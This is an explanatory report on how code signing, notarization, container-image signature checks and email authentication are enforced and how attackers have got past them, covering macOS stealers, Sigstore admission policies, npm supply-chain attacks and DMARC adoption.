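In December 2025 Jamf, which sells management and security software for Macs, reported a new version of MacSync Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data. Earlier versions had relied on victims to paste a command or drag a file into Terminal. *From ClickFix to code signed* (Xhaflaire, 2025) reports that the new version arrived as a notarized installer for a chat app.

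1. The victim opens the installer. Gatekeeper finds a valid signature and ticket and allows it.
2. The installer checks for an internet connection, and quits if there is none.
3. It downloads a script from the attackers' server.
4. It removes the quarantine mark from the script, runs it, and deletes it afterwards.

The installer was 25.5 megabytes, mostly because the attackers had padded it with unrelated PDF files. AppleInsider pointed out that it did not contain the malware itself. Some of the samples uploaded to VirusTotal triggered only one antivirus product, and others triggered up to thirteen.

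In a more elaborate case from July 2026, Xhaflaire (2026), in *CrashStealer*, traced a new password stealer to a notarized app called Werkbit, which posed as online meeting software. Downloading it from its website required a PIN, which kept away casual visitors and perhaps some researchers. Werkbit fetched a file from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the file contained the command for the next download. The final program imitated Apple's crash reporter, asked for the user's password, and collected data from about 80 cryptocurrency wallets and 14 password managers.

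Apple's scan could hardly have found CrashStealer inside Werkbit, because the uploaded app contained only code for downloading something and running it. Many legitimate apps contain such code too, for instance to update themselves. The attackers also control their server, so they could have offered a harmless file until Apple had issued the ticket. A ticket covers the version of the app that Apple scanned, but it doesn't cover what that version downloads later.

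Gatekeeper could in principle have examined the second program when it arrived, but Werkbit removed the program's quarantine mark and gave it an ad hoc signature. In Oakley's tests, only programs with that combination opened without a warning. Once a malicious app has passed Gatekeeper's check, it can exempt its downloads from checking.

### Is notarization only for show?

In 2019, the Mac developer Jeff Johnson predicted such an attack and suggested that notarization was "security theater." After the MacSync report, he repeated the charge and added that Apple's protections mostly punish users and honest developers. Tsai collected his posts in *Notarized Mac App That Downloads Malware* (2025).

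A week later Johnson partly changed his mind. He recalled XcodeGhost, a 2015 attack in which developers unknowingly used a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools, which put malicious code into their apps. A scan can protect an honest developer in that position. Johnson still thought it did little against someone who controls the app and is trying to get malware past it. The scan also looks only for known malware, so it would help more against a repeat of XcodeGhost than against a new attack of the same kind.

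Apple's case for notarization depends less on the scan than on Apple's ability to block software afterwards. Apple can revoke the developer's certificate or issue revocation tickets for particular files, including files it never notarized. It says that Macs check for new XProtect rules daily and check for these tickets in the background much more often. It says its full response to new malware takes "seconds, hours, and days."

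When Jamf analysed the MacSync installer, Apple had revoked none of its hashes. Jamf reported the developer account to Apple, which had revoked the certificate by the time Jamf published its findings on 22 December. Jamf did not say when it reported the account, so the time Apple took is unknown.

The attackers registered Werkbit's website in late June 2026, at about the time they built the app. MacRumors' *CrashStealer Malware Impersonates Apple Tool to Steal Mac Passwords and Crypto* (2026) reported on 15 July that Apple had revoked the app's signing credentials, so Werkbit was usable for roughly two or three weeks. Jamf found an early copy of the stealer in May, not the notarized app, so MacRumors' May date for the first sighting makes Apple look slower than it was.

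This is quick compared with the 171-day average for signed Windows malware, but two Mac cases are far too few for a fair comparison. In both cases, Apple acted after an outside company found the malware. Sending a revocation to every Mac in seconds doesn't help until someone notices the problem. Apple's notarization records are also private, unlike its log of the software on the servers that run some of its AI features.

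Even a fast revocation does little for someone who has already opened the app, because a password stealer needs to run only once. CrashStealer also copied itself and re-signed the copy on each Mac, which changed its hash, so a revocation ticket for one file would not match the next victim's copy. XProtect's rules can recognise variants, but they arrive more slowly than revocations. The Eclectic Light Company noted on 10 July that Apple had not updated the rules since 2 June, after a long period of updating them almost weekly. Jamf was detecting CrashStealer on people's Macs during that gap.

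Johnson's charge is too strong, then, but Apple's defence covers less than it seems to. Attackers who want a ticket need a developer account, and they lose it when someone reports them. That makes attacks harder, and the turn to Terminal suggests that many attackers preferred to avoid these obstacles. But Oakley warned in an April 2026 article, listed in The Eclectic Light Company's *Notarization*, that fraudulent apps are "commonly notarised," so a ticket is poor evidence that an unfamiliar app is safe.

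### The outage of November 2020

Until 2019, each Mac is believed to have kept a list of revoked certificates, which Apple updated every couple of weeks. After August 2019, Apple stopped updating the list and instead had Macs check a developer's certificate with an Apple server when the user opened an app, so a revocation could take effect much sooner.

In November 2020 that server had an outage, which Tsai's index listed on 13 November under the headline "Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch." It affected ordinary apps that people had already installed and whose developers had done nothing wrong. Stapled tickets couldn't help, because they can't show whether a revocation has happened since the ticket was issued.

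Apple had designed this check to fail open, so a Mac with no internet connection skipped it and opened the app as usual. During the outage, though, Macs could still reach the server and waited for its slow response. For users, the result was much the same as failing closed. A check that fails open also needs a short time limit, or a slow server can keep apps from opening.

If macOS fails open, meaning it opens an app whenever the server is unreachable, malware with a revoked certificate works on any Mac that is offline, and an attacker who can block the connection can cause this deliberately. Failing closed would prevent this, but then every fault at Apple would stop people all over the world from using their software, and nobody could open an app on a plane. Apple's customers would notice an outage far more often than a revoked app, so a consumer product is likely to fail open.

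Checking at every launch also raised a privacy objection, because the requests revealed something to Apple about which developers' apps a person used. Users wanted a setting to opt out. Tsai complained in headlines that there was still no such setting in March 2022, and in October 2023 that Apple had quietly dropped the idea.

Delivering revocation tickets in the background avoids much of the problem, because a Mac can check tickets it has already received. But a Mac that has been offline for a month decides whether to open apps using month-old information.

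### Changes in macOS 27

Apple released macOS 27 Golden Gate on 14 September 2026. In January, Oakley had found no announced changes to the rules on certificates, notarization or ad hoc signatures, and thought any were unlikely soon. The main changes concern what an app can do after it opens.

An XProtect update in August added rules that block all but a few named apps from certain folders, such as those where browsers keep their data. The first list named eight apps, which macOS identifies by their developer and the app's own signing identity. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) interprets this as an implicit admission of the limits of notarization, because a notarization ticket alone doesn't give an app access to these folders. The rules would make it harder for a program like CrashStealer to collect browser data, even if it had arrived through a notarized app. They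 appear to work only in macOS 27, which doesn't run on Intel Macs.

Apple has also been testing stricter permissions for macOS 27.3, which it expected to release in December 2026. According to International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*, the changes respond to AI agents, which operate other apps on a user's behalf and often request access to the whole disk. Users will be able to choose which apps an agent may control and require it to ask permission each time.

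Granting one of these permissions takes nine clicks in the test version, according to *macOS 27.3*, an article on the German site ifun.de. The developer Wojciech Kulik complained there that the warnings mix up what the permission allows with what a malicious app might do. Well-known window-arranging tools need the same permission and will show the same warnings. Apps that already have access to the whole disk will keep it.

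## From 2021: Kubernetes clusters that admit only signed images

By default, Kubernetes runs any image it can download, signed or unsigned. The cluster's owner decides whether to check images at all, writes the rule, and chooses which issuers to trust. On a Mac, Apple writes the rule, though the owner can override its refusals.

### Images, tags and digests

A container is a running program that the operating system isolates from others on the same server. It starts from a container image, which the server downloads ("pulls") from a registry, a store of images such as the public Docker Hub.

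An image usually has a tag, such as shop:2.1 or shop:latest, which the publisher can move to a different image at any time. The image also has a digest, a SHA-256 hash of the image that always refers to the same contents.

Kubernetes assigns containers to servers, restarts containers that crash, and starts replacements elsewhere when a server fails. A person or deployment program runs an image by sending a request to the cluster's API server, which receives commands for the whole cluster.

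### How Sigstore avoids long-lived keys

A publisher who signs with an ordinary private key has to protect it for years, and Realtek and JMicron failed to protect theirs. Sigstore, which began in 2021, lets publishers sign without keeping a key. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) lists it among the most visible newer signing systems and notes that the Linux Foundation backs it. The procedure below follows *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), a usability study of Sigstore based on interviews with 17 practitioners.

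1. The builder logs in with an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and receives a token, a short signed statement of who has logged in. The builder can also be an automated workflow, in which case the service that runs the workflow supplies the token.
2. Cosign, Sigstore's signing program, creates a new pair of keys. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, which is Sigstore's certificate authority.
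3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the builder's identity. The certificate lasts about ten minutes.
4. Cosign signs the image's digest with the private key and then discards the key.
5. Rekor, a transparency log, records the signature and the certificate.
6. Later, a verifier checks that the signature matches the image, that the certificate comes from Fulcio and names the expected identity, and that there is proof of the log entry.

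The signature stays usable long after the certificate expires, because the verifier can check that the signing took place within those ten minutes. The date comes from the log or a separate timestamp service, so a signer can't simply claim an earlier one, the way attackers did when they signed new Windows drivers with old certificates.

There is also no stored signing key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the builder's account or the workflow can still get a valid signature. The real owner may then find the entry in the public log, as domain owners can with false web certificates.

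### The check at the API server

Signing an image has no effect on a cluster until somebody installs an admission controller, a program that the API server consults before it accepts a request. Sigstore's version, policy-controller, takes four commands to set up, according to Sigstore's *Installation*. Kyverno, a controller for many kinds of rules, can check the same signatures, and Docker (2026) lists Kyverno among the ways to enforce signatures.

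With policy-controller, a request goes through these steps:

1. A deployment program asks the API server to run shop:2.1.
2. The API server checks that the sender may make such a request, then passes it to the controller.
3. The controller looks up which digest the tag currently points to and replaces the tag in the request with that digest.
4. It fetches the signatures for the digest and compares them with the cluster's policies.
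5. It tells the API server to accept or refuse. If the answer is no, the sender gets an error and nothing starts.
6. If the answer is yes, one of the cluster's servers pulls the image by its digest and runs it.

The controller also checks larger requests, such as an instruction to keep ten copies of a program running. Otherwise, according to Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*, the cluster could accept the instruction and then block each copy, which would confuse the person who sent it.

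### A policy that names one workflow

Suppose a shop builds its website with GitHub Actions, a GitHub service that runs automated workflows. Its policy has three parts:

- Images covered: everything in the shop's own registry
- Identity provider: GitHub Actions
- Identity: the workflow release.yml, on the main branch of the shop's website repository

Checking the signer's identity is essential. A rule that required only a valid Sigstore signature would stop very few attackers, because anyone with a suitable account can get one.

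| Image | Signature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Built by release.yml on the main branch | Valid, with the expected identity | The cluster runs it |
| Built on a developer's laptop | None | The cluster refuses it |
| Built on the same laptop and signed with the developer's Google account | Valid and logged, but the identity is a person's | The cluster refuses it |
| Built by a test workflow in the same repository | Valid and logged, but the identity is another workflow's | The cluster refuses it |

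The policy rejects the developer's images even if nothing is wrong with them, so that new code can reach customers only through a workflow the company has approved, usually after a colleague has reviewed the code.

Suppose the controller checks shop:2.1 at 10:00 and finds a good signature. At 10:01 an attacker with a stolen registry password points the tag at a malicious image, and at 10:02 a server pulls the image it has been told to run. Because the controller replaced the tag with a digest, the server gets the image that the controller checked. If the server had pulled shop:2.1 by its tag, it would have run the malicious image. The next time somebody tries to run shop:2.1, the controller looks up the new digest, finds no signature from release.yml, and rejects the request.

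Attackers do move tags. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how attackers published malicious versions of Trivy, Aqua Security's security scanner, in March 2026. They used stolen credentials, which Docker Hub accepted because they were genuine. Aqua deleted the first malicious image that evening, but within about five hours the attackers had pointed the "latest" tag at malicious content again. Over roughly three days, anyone who pulled that tag could get a program that stole passwords and keys.

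Docker advised users to request images by digest, but added that this alone isn't enough. A digest guarantees the same contents every time but doesn't identify who built them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trivy Supply Chain Attack Expands With New Compromised Docker Images* (2026) reports that the attackers uploaded two later versions without matching releases on GitHub. A policy that accepted only images from Aqua's release workflow would probably have refused those two. It might have admitted the first, because the attackers had also broken into the system that built Aqua's software.

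### What happens when the controller fails

A Kubernetes setting determines what the API server does if the controller crashes or takes too long to answer (more than ten seconds by default). The server refuses the request if the setting is "Fail", which is called failing closed, and accepts it if the setting is "Ignore", which is called failing open.

Failing closed is risky for a cluster because a fault in one server can take down the shop. Suppose a server breaks down at night with forty containers on it, including the only copy of the controller. Kubernetes tries to start replacements on other servers, but the API server must check each one with the controller. It can't reach the controller, so it refuses them. If the check also applies to the controller's own image, the controller can't restart, and somebody has to switch off the check by hand.

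Operators reduce this risk by running several copies of the controller and exempting the namespace it runs in. A namespace is a named section of a cluster, often one for each team or product. Failing open avoids the outage but lets an attacker who can crash or overload the controller get unsigned images in.

The setting applies only when the controller gives no usable answer. If the controller is running but the registry that holds the signatures is down, the controller finds no valid signature and refuses the image, which may surprise a company that chose to fail open.

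### Which images and namespaces the check covers

The controller can be running properly and still admit most images. Some of its defaults are strict, but one is lenient and easy to miss.

| Setting in Sigstore's controller | Default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces covered | Only those that somebody has labelled for checking | All except those that somebody has excluded |
| Image that matches no policy | Refuse | Warn or allow |
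| Image that fails a policy | Refuse | Warn and allow |
| Images that have no signatures | Refuse if a policy requires one | Allow everything from a chosen registry without checking |

Only the first row is lenient. GitHub offers a ready-made policy that rejects images from outside the customer's own organisation, but warns that it has no effect until the customer chooses which namespaces it covers. Someone who installs everything but overlooks that step has a working controller that refuses nothing. Covering every namespace by default would prevent this, but Sigstore warns that it may cause problems in the namespaces Kubernetes uses for its own components.

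The second default can instead block an image that has nothing wrong with it. In a tutorial by the software security company Chainguard, the reader labels a namespace and tries to start a web server before writing any policy. The controller rejects the image with the message "no matching policies".

The warning option is an audit mode, which Sigstore suggests using while a company introduces the check. The warning goes to the sender of the request, which in many companies is a deployment program rather than a person. The warnings can therefore accumulate in a log that nobody reads, leaving the company with little idea of what enforcement would break.

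Exemptions are harder to avoid altogether because many clusters run helper containers from outside suppliers who don't sign their images. The controller lets an operator write a rule that admits such images without a check. The rule might cover only one helper image, but a rule that covers a whole public registry where anyone can publish would also admit an attacker's image.

An image must satisfy every policy that matches it, but within each policy it needs a signature from only one of the listed signers. An exemption written as a separate policy that passes everything therefore can't cancel a strict one. But if an operator adds "always pass" as an alternative inside the strict policy, every image satisfies that policy.

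The same logic lets the operator withdraw approval of a bad image by writing a policy that matches its digest and always fails. Fulcio's certificates expire within minutes, so revoking one later would achieve little, and the image's signature remains valid. The policy blocks new requests for the image in that cluster. Containers that are already running continue until somebody stops them, and other companies' clusters need their own rule.

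### The owner can remove the check

An administrator with full rights can delete the controller's registration with the API server in one command, and the cluster then accepts unsigned images again. By default the controller cannot block the deletion, because Kubernetes does not submit changes in that registration to the controllers. If it did, a faulty controller could block its own removal.

Smaller changes can have the same result. Anyone allowed to edit a namespace's labels can exempt it from the check, and anyone allowed to edit policies can add an identity to the accepted list. Someone with administrator access to one of the servers may not need to change anything, because they can start containers there directly, without going through the API server, which enforces the check.

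Companies can divide these powers. The shop might let its web developers start programs in their own namespace, while a separate team controls the policies and the servers. The developers then can't switch off the rule, but the other team still could at any time. The company restrains that team through its own supervision, such as requiring a second person to approve changes or recording the team's commands in a log it can't edit.

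Nobody outside the company takes part in this. The company admits only signed images for its own protection or because a customer or regulator asks it to, and it can stop when the rule becomes inconvenient. Chrome, by contrast, could threaten CAs with the loss of their customers, and Microsoft and Apple set the defaults on other people's computers.

Sigstore's controller relies on the public Fulcio certificate authority and Rekor log by default, but operators can choose others. Some companies run private copies, whose entries outsiders can't see.

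### How many images have signatures

Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, measured signing on Docker Hub and three other registries. They counted only projects with at least five versions and tested whether each signature was valid. These are the results for 2023:

| Registry | Artifacts with a signature | Signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|
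| Maven Central, for Java software | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub, for container images | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI, for Python software | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face, for AI models | 0.1% | 23.9% |

The simplest explanation for the gap is that Maven Central has required signatures since 2005 and the other three registries have not. Changes over time support this explanation. Signing on PyPI declined after the registry removed features in 2018 that had encouraged it. Signing on Docker Hub rose in early 2020, a few months after the site began showing more information about where images came from.

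Well-publicised attacks had no such effect. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no clear rise in signing after the SolarWinds attack of December 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in a widely used network management product. Signing on Docker Hub also hardly changed in the nine months after its own break-in in April 2019, which left more than 100,000 users having to secure their accounts. However, publishers who had signed once usually kept doing it. Outside Maven Central, an artifact was about 40 times more likely to be signed if an earlier artifact from the same project had been signed.

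Docker Hub's signatures were all valid because its signing tool doesn't let a publisher upload a faulty one. The 1.0% signing rate probably understates how many images are signed, because the researchers counted only signatures made with Docker Content Trust, Docker's own system, and not those made with Cosign.

Maven Central made publishers attach signatures, but few people seem to have checked them. More than a quarter of the signatures failed the researchers' test. Over half of the failures involved keys that had since expired, most of which were still valid on the day of signing. But about 12% of all signatures failed for other reasons, such as a public key that the researchers couldn't find on any of the servers they searched. If many users' computers had refused these packages, the publishers would have heard about it quickly.

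### How many clusters refuse unsigned images

The share of images that are signed gives only an upper limit on how often a cluster could require a signature. It is much harder to find out how many clusters refuse unsigned images. Anyone can look up a domain's DMARC policy, but only the people who run a cluster can see its admission rules, and there seems to be no public count.

The best evidence is indirect. For *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024), Kalu, Singla and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners from 13 organisations about where they create signatures and where they check them.

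- All 18 said their organisations signed their finished products.
- Fourteen said their teams signed what came out of the build process.
- Three reported some checking of signatures on software from outside suppliers.
- Two, both from the same organisation, said they checked the build's signature before deployment.

One engineer thought everyone on the team signed their changes to the code, but nobody checked: "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen."

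Eighteen people are too few for a meaningful percentage. The researchers began with the organising committee of a Kubernetes conference, then asked those people and other contacts for more names, so the sample was full of specialists in software security. Checking before deployment is probably rarer among ordinary companies. Such a check can also be a step in a script that a hurried engineer skips, which makes it weaker than a cluster that refuses unsigned images.

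Practitioners mentioned key management most often as an obstacle. They had to create keys, store them safely and get the public keys to everyone who needed to verify signatures. Several saw Sigstore as a solution. Others had trouble fitting the newer tools into existing systems, and one described how hard it was to persuade teams that had been signing in their own way for years to change.

These difficulties mostly affect the signer, and easier signing won't by itself lead anyone to refuse unsigned images. Most of the practitioners also doubted the value of checking signatures on open-source software, since few projects sign their software and a signature doesn't show that an unknown signer is trustworthy. They relied on code review and vulnerability scans instead. A company has more reason to require signatures on images it builds itself, because it knows whose signature to expect.

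### Docker Content Trust

Docker had offered a check on the user's side, Docker Content Trust, since 2015. Users who turned it on could pull an image by its tag only if the publisher had signed that tag. It was off by default, and Docker (2025) reported that fewer than 0.05% of pulls from Docker Hub used it.

A lack of signed images can't fully explain such a low figure. Docker signed its Official Images, which include many of the site's most popular downloads, so plenty of users could have turned on the check and noticed little difference. They had no strong reason to, and the check could only make a pull fail.

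In 2025 the check began to fail for the people who did use it. Nobody was maintaining the underlying software any longer. The oldest certificates for the Official Images were due to expire from 8 August, and Docker couldn't easily replace them because users' machines kept old copies without refreshing them. On 29 July Docker announced that pulls of these images would start to fail on machines with the check turned on, and its workaround was to turn the check off.

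Docker is now shutting down the whole service. In July and August 2026 it held four planned outages of about four hours each, so that companies still depending on Content Trust would find out while they had time to change. The first two outages stopped signing and the other two stopped verification. The final shutdown is set for 8 December 2026. Docker recommends switching to Cosign or to Notation, another signing tool, but it can't sign other publishers' images, so each publisher has to switch separately.

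Operators of Kubernetes clusters that check Content Trust signatures also have to change their rules before December. If they miss the date and their check fails closed, new containers won't start, and the quickest fix will again be to remove the check.

### Malicious packages with valid proof of origin

In 2026 attackers twice published malicious code on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, with genuine proof that it came from the expected workflow. These packages were not container images, but npm uses Sigstore to sign build provenance, a statement of which workflow built a package and from which source code. A cluster policy like the shop's relies on the same information.

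On 11 May, the first attack hit TanStack, a collection of tools for building websites. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software build systems, reconstructed the attack.

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, as any stranger may do on GitHub. One of TanStack's workflows was set up so that it ran the proposed code with the project's own permissions.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded components that several workflows shared.
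3. Later the real release workflow ran and loaded the files from the cache.
4. The malicious code searched the computer's memory for the token that the workflow used to log in, and used it to publish packages directly to npm.

The attacker published 84 malicious artifacts across 42 TanStack packages, and the malware then spread to more than 170 packages from other publishers. The provenance of TanStack's packages listed the correct repository, workflow and branch, because the attacker's code was running inside that workflow. The SLSA project acknowledges that a check for the expected builder would have passed. The shop's policy would also have admitted an image signed this way.

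SLSA blames the build system. Its Level 3 requires that one build can't plant files in a cache that another uses, and that code inside a build can't reach the signing credentials. TanStack's system didn't meet those requirements, although several news reports said that the packages had valid Level 3 provenance. SLSA's diagnosis is correct, and meeting the requirements would have stopped this attack. But a relying party that sees only a valid signature and a familiar name can't tell whether the build system met them. It also has to know how well the named workflow is protected.

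Three weeks later, on 1 June, attackers took over the GitHub account of an employee at the software company Red Hat. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the attackers added malicious code to several of Red Hat's repositories without review and used the company's own workflows to build it. At least 32 packages, with about 80,000 weekly downloads in total, were released with valid provenance. A practitioner interviewed by Kalu and colleagues had called signing with a GitHub identity much better than managing keys, "unless my GitHub identity has been compromised."

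Stronger isolation between builds would not have stopped the Red Hat attack, because the workflow correctly built the code it received. A relying party could demand a second signed statement, also defined by SLSA, that the code went through the required review. An attacker with one employee's account would then also need a second person's approval. This would also help against a dishonest employee, as long as that employee can't change the review rules.

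When the shop's release workflow builds a new version of the website, it may pull in hundreds of npm packages, one of which could be malicious. The workflow still signs the finished image, and the cluster runs it because it finds the right identity and a proper log entry. This can happen even if nobody at the shop has made a mistake with keys, accounts or policies.

One defence is to have an independent party build the same source code on separate machines. If the two results differ, something has interfered with one of the builds. This would have exposed TanStack's packages but not Red Hat's, where the malicious code was in the source itself, and it works only for software whose builds produce identical files each time. SLSA also found a warning sign in the TanStack case that takes much less work to check. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure, and an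 alert for packages published during a failed run could have revealed the attack within minutes. The usual tools for verifying provenance don't check whether the run succeeded.

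## 2024 to 2026: Large mail providers require authentication

The owner of a Kubernetes cluster decides which signatures to require, but DMARC relies on the owner of the domain in the From line to ask receivers to reject mail that fails authentication. Few owners had done so by 2024, when Google and Yahoo began to require authentication from anyone who sends a lot of mail to their users. Microsoft did the same for its consumer mail in 2025.

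A large provider can therefore refuse unauthenticated mail either because the domain's owner has published a p=reject policy or because the mail breaks the provider's own rule for bulk senders, which applies whatever the owner's policy.

### What the providers require

Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, announced Gmail's rule in October 2023, the month in which Yahoo announced similar requirements. A bulk sender has to meet three conditions on authentication:

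- SPF and DKIM both pass.
- At least one of them passes for a domain that matches the From line.
- The domain has a DMARC entry, for which p=none is enough.

Gmail can accept p=none because it is applying its own rule and doesn't need the domain owner to request a refusal.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts a domain and its subdomains together, so 2,500 messages from shop.example and 2,500 from news.shop.example reach the threshold. A domain that reaches it once remains a bulk sender permanently. Mail to accounts that companies rent from Google is exempt. Yahoo's definition is vaguer. According to Mailgun, an email-sending service, Yahoo product director Marcel Becker thinks any organisation that regularly sends mass mail should consider itself a bulk sender.

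Gmail also requires encrypted connections, one-click unsubscribing from marketing mail, and a spam complaint rate below 0.3%, or fewer than 15 complaints per 5,000 messages. Authentication makes the complaint limit more useful because Google can reliably attribute complaints to a domain.

Microsoft's rule for Outlook.com, Hotmail and its other consumer services took effect on 5 May 2025. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* gives the same threshold of 5,000 messages and the same three conditions. An example shows how this differs from honouring a DMARC policy. A garden shop sends a newsletter to 6,000 Outlook.com users, and a café sends a dozen messages a day.

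| Message | DMARC | Outlook.com's rule for large senders |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's newsletter, with SPF and DKIM in order and p=none | Passes | Accept |
| The same newsletter with a broken DKIM signature | Passes through SPF | Refuse |
| A forgery in the shop's name, with p=none | Fails, but the owner has asked for nothing | Refuse |
| A forgery in the café's name, with p=none | Fails, but the owner has asked for nothing | Does not apply |
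| A forgery in the café's name, with p=reject | Fails, and the owner has asked for rejection | Does not apply |

The case in the second row has happened. Microsoft's help site describes a domain whose mail passed SPF and DMARC but failed DKIM, and Outlook.com refused it. The result in the third row follows from Microsoft's wording that every message from a domain that has reached the threshold must meet the conditions. The rule can thus protect the name of a large sender whose owner never asked for rejection, but it doesn't protect the café's.

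### From delays to refusals

In February 2024, Gmail began returning temporary errors for a small portion of the mail that broke the rules, according to the Google notice quoted in TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam*. A server that receives a temporary error is expected to try again later, so the sender is warned and the mail is usually only delayed. Google's errors also include a code for the cause, such as a failed DKIM check. In April, Gmail gradually began rejecting mail that broke the rules. Google set June 2024 as the earliest date for enforcing the requirements for a DMARC entry and one-click unsubscribing.

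An error code also reaches people who never read the announcement. In Mailgun's survey of senders, 36.9% said they weren't familiar with the new requirements.

In November 2025 Gmail increased both temporary and permanent rejections, but it still treats a missing DMARC entry more leniently than failed authentication. Google lists permanent refusal codes for failed SPF and failed DKIM but none for a missing DMARC entry. In one place Google says that a sender without an entry only loses access to delivery support, and in another it gives a code for slowing that sender's mail.

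Microsoft announced its authentication rule on 2 April 2025 and changed it on 29 April, six days before it took effect, to reject mail that fails authentication instead of sending it to junk first (Puneeth, 2025, *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*). According to Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*, Microsoft did this so that neither senders nor recipients would wonder why a message was in the junk folder. The reasoning is sound, because a sender learns of a rejection immediately but may never learn that a message went to junk. Yet in August 2026, Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still said that failing mail would go to junk first and be rejected only if the problem continued.

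### More DMARC entries, fewer requests for rejection

Google credits its rule with a large effect. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's figures for 2024: a 65% reduction in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, and 265 billion fewer such messages. Google published no baseline. If both figures describe the same mail, Gmail users would have received about 408 billion unauthenticated messages without the rule, and still received about 143 billion with it. Outsiders can't check the figures, which don't separate honest senders who fixed their settings from spammers who learned to authenticate.

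The public DMARC entries give firmer evidence. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, in *From Matrix to Metrics*, scanned 100,000 of the world's most popular domains every day from April to December 2025. They took the domains from Tranco, a ranking designed to resist manipulation. They also checked whether a policy covered subdomains and all failing mail, because an owner can publish p=reject and then weaken it with either exception. On 1 April 2025 the domains divided as follows:

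| DMARC entry | Domains |
|---|---|
| None, or the scan could not retrieve one | 44,414 |
| Invalid, for example because of a typing error | 625 |
| Valid, but leaves the domain or its subdomains unprotected | 28,133 |
| Covers only a percentage of failing mail | 983 |
| Asks for at least quarantine of all failing mail | 11,163 |
| Asks for rejection of all failing mail | 14,682 |

More than half of the domains (55.6%) had an entry, but only about a quarter asked receivers to quarantine or reject all failing mail. By December, the share with an entry had risen to 58.4%, and the share that both asked for full rejection and received reports had risen from 13.1% to 14.8%.

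Microsoft's rule and Gmail's stricter enforcement both began during those eight months, but Länge and colleagues found steady growth among these domains, with no sharp jump at either date. The providers' rules may have had a large effect earlier, since many bulk senders had probably complied in 2024. Popular websites also don't necessarily send bulk mail.

Of the 4,069 domains that went from no DMARC entry to a valid one, 31.4% began with an entry that gave no effective protection and didn't ask for reports. Länge and colleagues point out that the only advantage of such an entry is that it exists, which may satisfy Google, Yahoo or Microsoft. Another 31.5% began with an entry that gave no protection but asked for reports, which is the sensible way to prepare for a stricter policy. At least 185 domains introduced a quarantine policy with reports and then removed the whole entry, probably because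 legitimate mail was failing.

Two companies that sell DMARC services have published later counts. EasyDMARC (2026) examined 1.8 million domains. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* reports a scan that his company, Palisade, ran on 14 August 2026.

| Count | Domains examined | With a DMARC entry | Asking for quarantine or rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
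| Länge and colleagues, April 2025 | 100,000 | 55.6% | 25.8% |
| EasyDMARC, 2026 | 1.8 million | 52.1% | 22.9% |
| Chenard, August 2026 | 99,300 | 58.1% | 37.2% |

The shares in the last column are of all domains examined, including those without an entry. Palisade's figure may be higher because it is from a later date, covers a different list of domains or uses a looser definition than that of Länge and colleagues, who excluded policies that left subdomains unprotected.

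EasyDMARC found a DMARC entry at 47.7% of the domains it examined in 2025. It attributes the surge between 2023 and 2025 to the mail providers' requirements, which is plausible, although the company profits from demand for DMARC. A 2025 study by Kondo and colleagues, cited by Länge and colleagues, found an entry at about half of the million most popular domains, compared with 5.1% in January 2018. The providers' rules gave domain owners a reason to publish an entry but no direct reason to adopt a policy stricter than p=none.

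### What RFC 9989 tells receivers

In May 2026 the IETF replaced the 2015 DMARC specification with RFC 9989, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, eds., 2026). The new specification tells receivers in three places, with varying wording, not to reject a message solely because the domain's owner published p=reject.

| Section | Wording | What the receiver should do |
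|---|---|---|
| 5.4, on enforcing policies | "SHOULD NOT" reject | Apply other knowledge and analysis, to spare legitimate mail |
| 7.4, on mailing lists and forwarding | "MUST NOT" reject | The same, and treat the message as if the policy were quarantine when it has nothing else to go on |
| 8, on full participation in DMARC | "MUST NOT" reject | No further instruction |

In IETF standards, "SHOULD NOT" permits exceptions for good reasons and "MUST NOT" permits none. A provider that rejects every failing message under p=reject might be able to justify this under section 5.4 if it had a good reason, but it would break section 7.4. Section 8 might not apply to a provider that says it participates in DMARC only partly, but section 7.4 has no such limit. Following the stricter wording is safest because it satisfies all three sections.

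Providers can still enforce their own rules for bulk senders, because a provider that refuses mail for breaking those rules isn't acting solely on p=reject.

Domain owners are also told that they "SHOULD NOT" publish p=reject, the policy Yahoo and AOL adopted in 2014, if their users might post to mailing lists. An owner who still wants to publish it should first publish p=none for at least a month, then p=quarantine for just as long, and compare what happened to the mail under each. The owner should then tell users to stay off mailing lists or warn them that their posts may not arrive. A domain with p=reject must also sign its mail with DKIM, so that forwarded messages can still pass.

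Herr and Levine write that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail, that few organisations consider how their policies affect it, and that "it is unlikely that any advice in this document will change that." Because list operators already rewrite the From line, receivers and organisations face little pressure to change.

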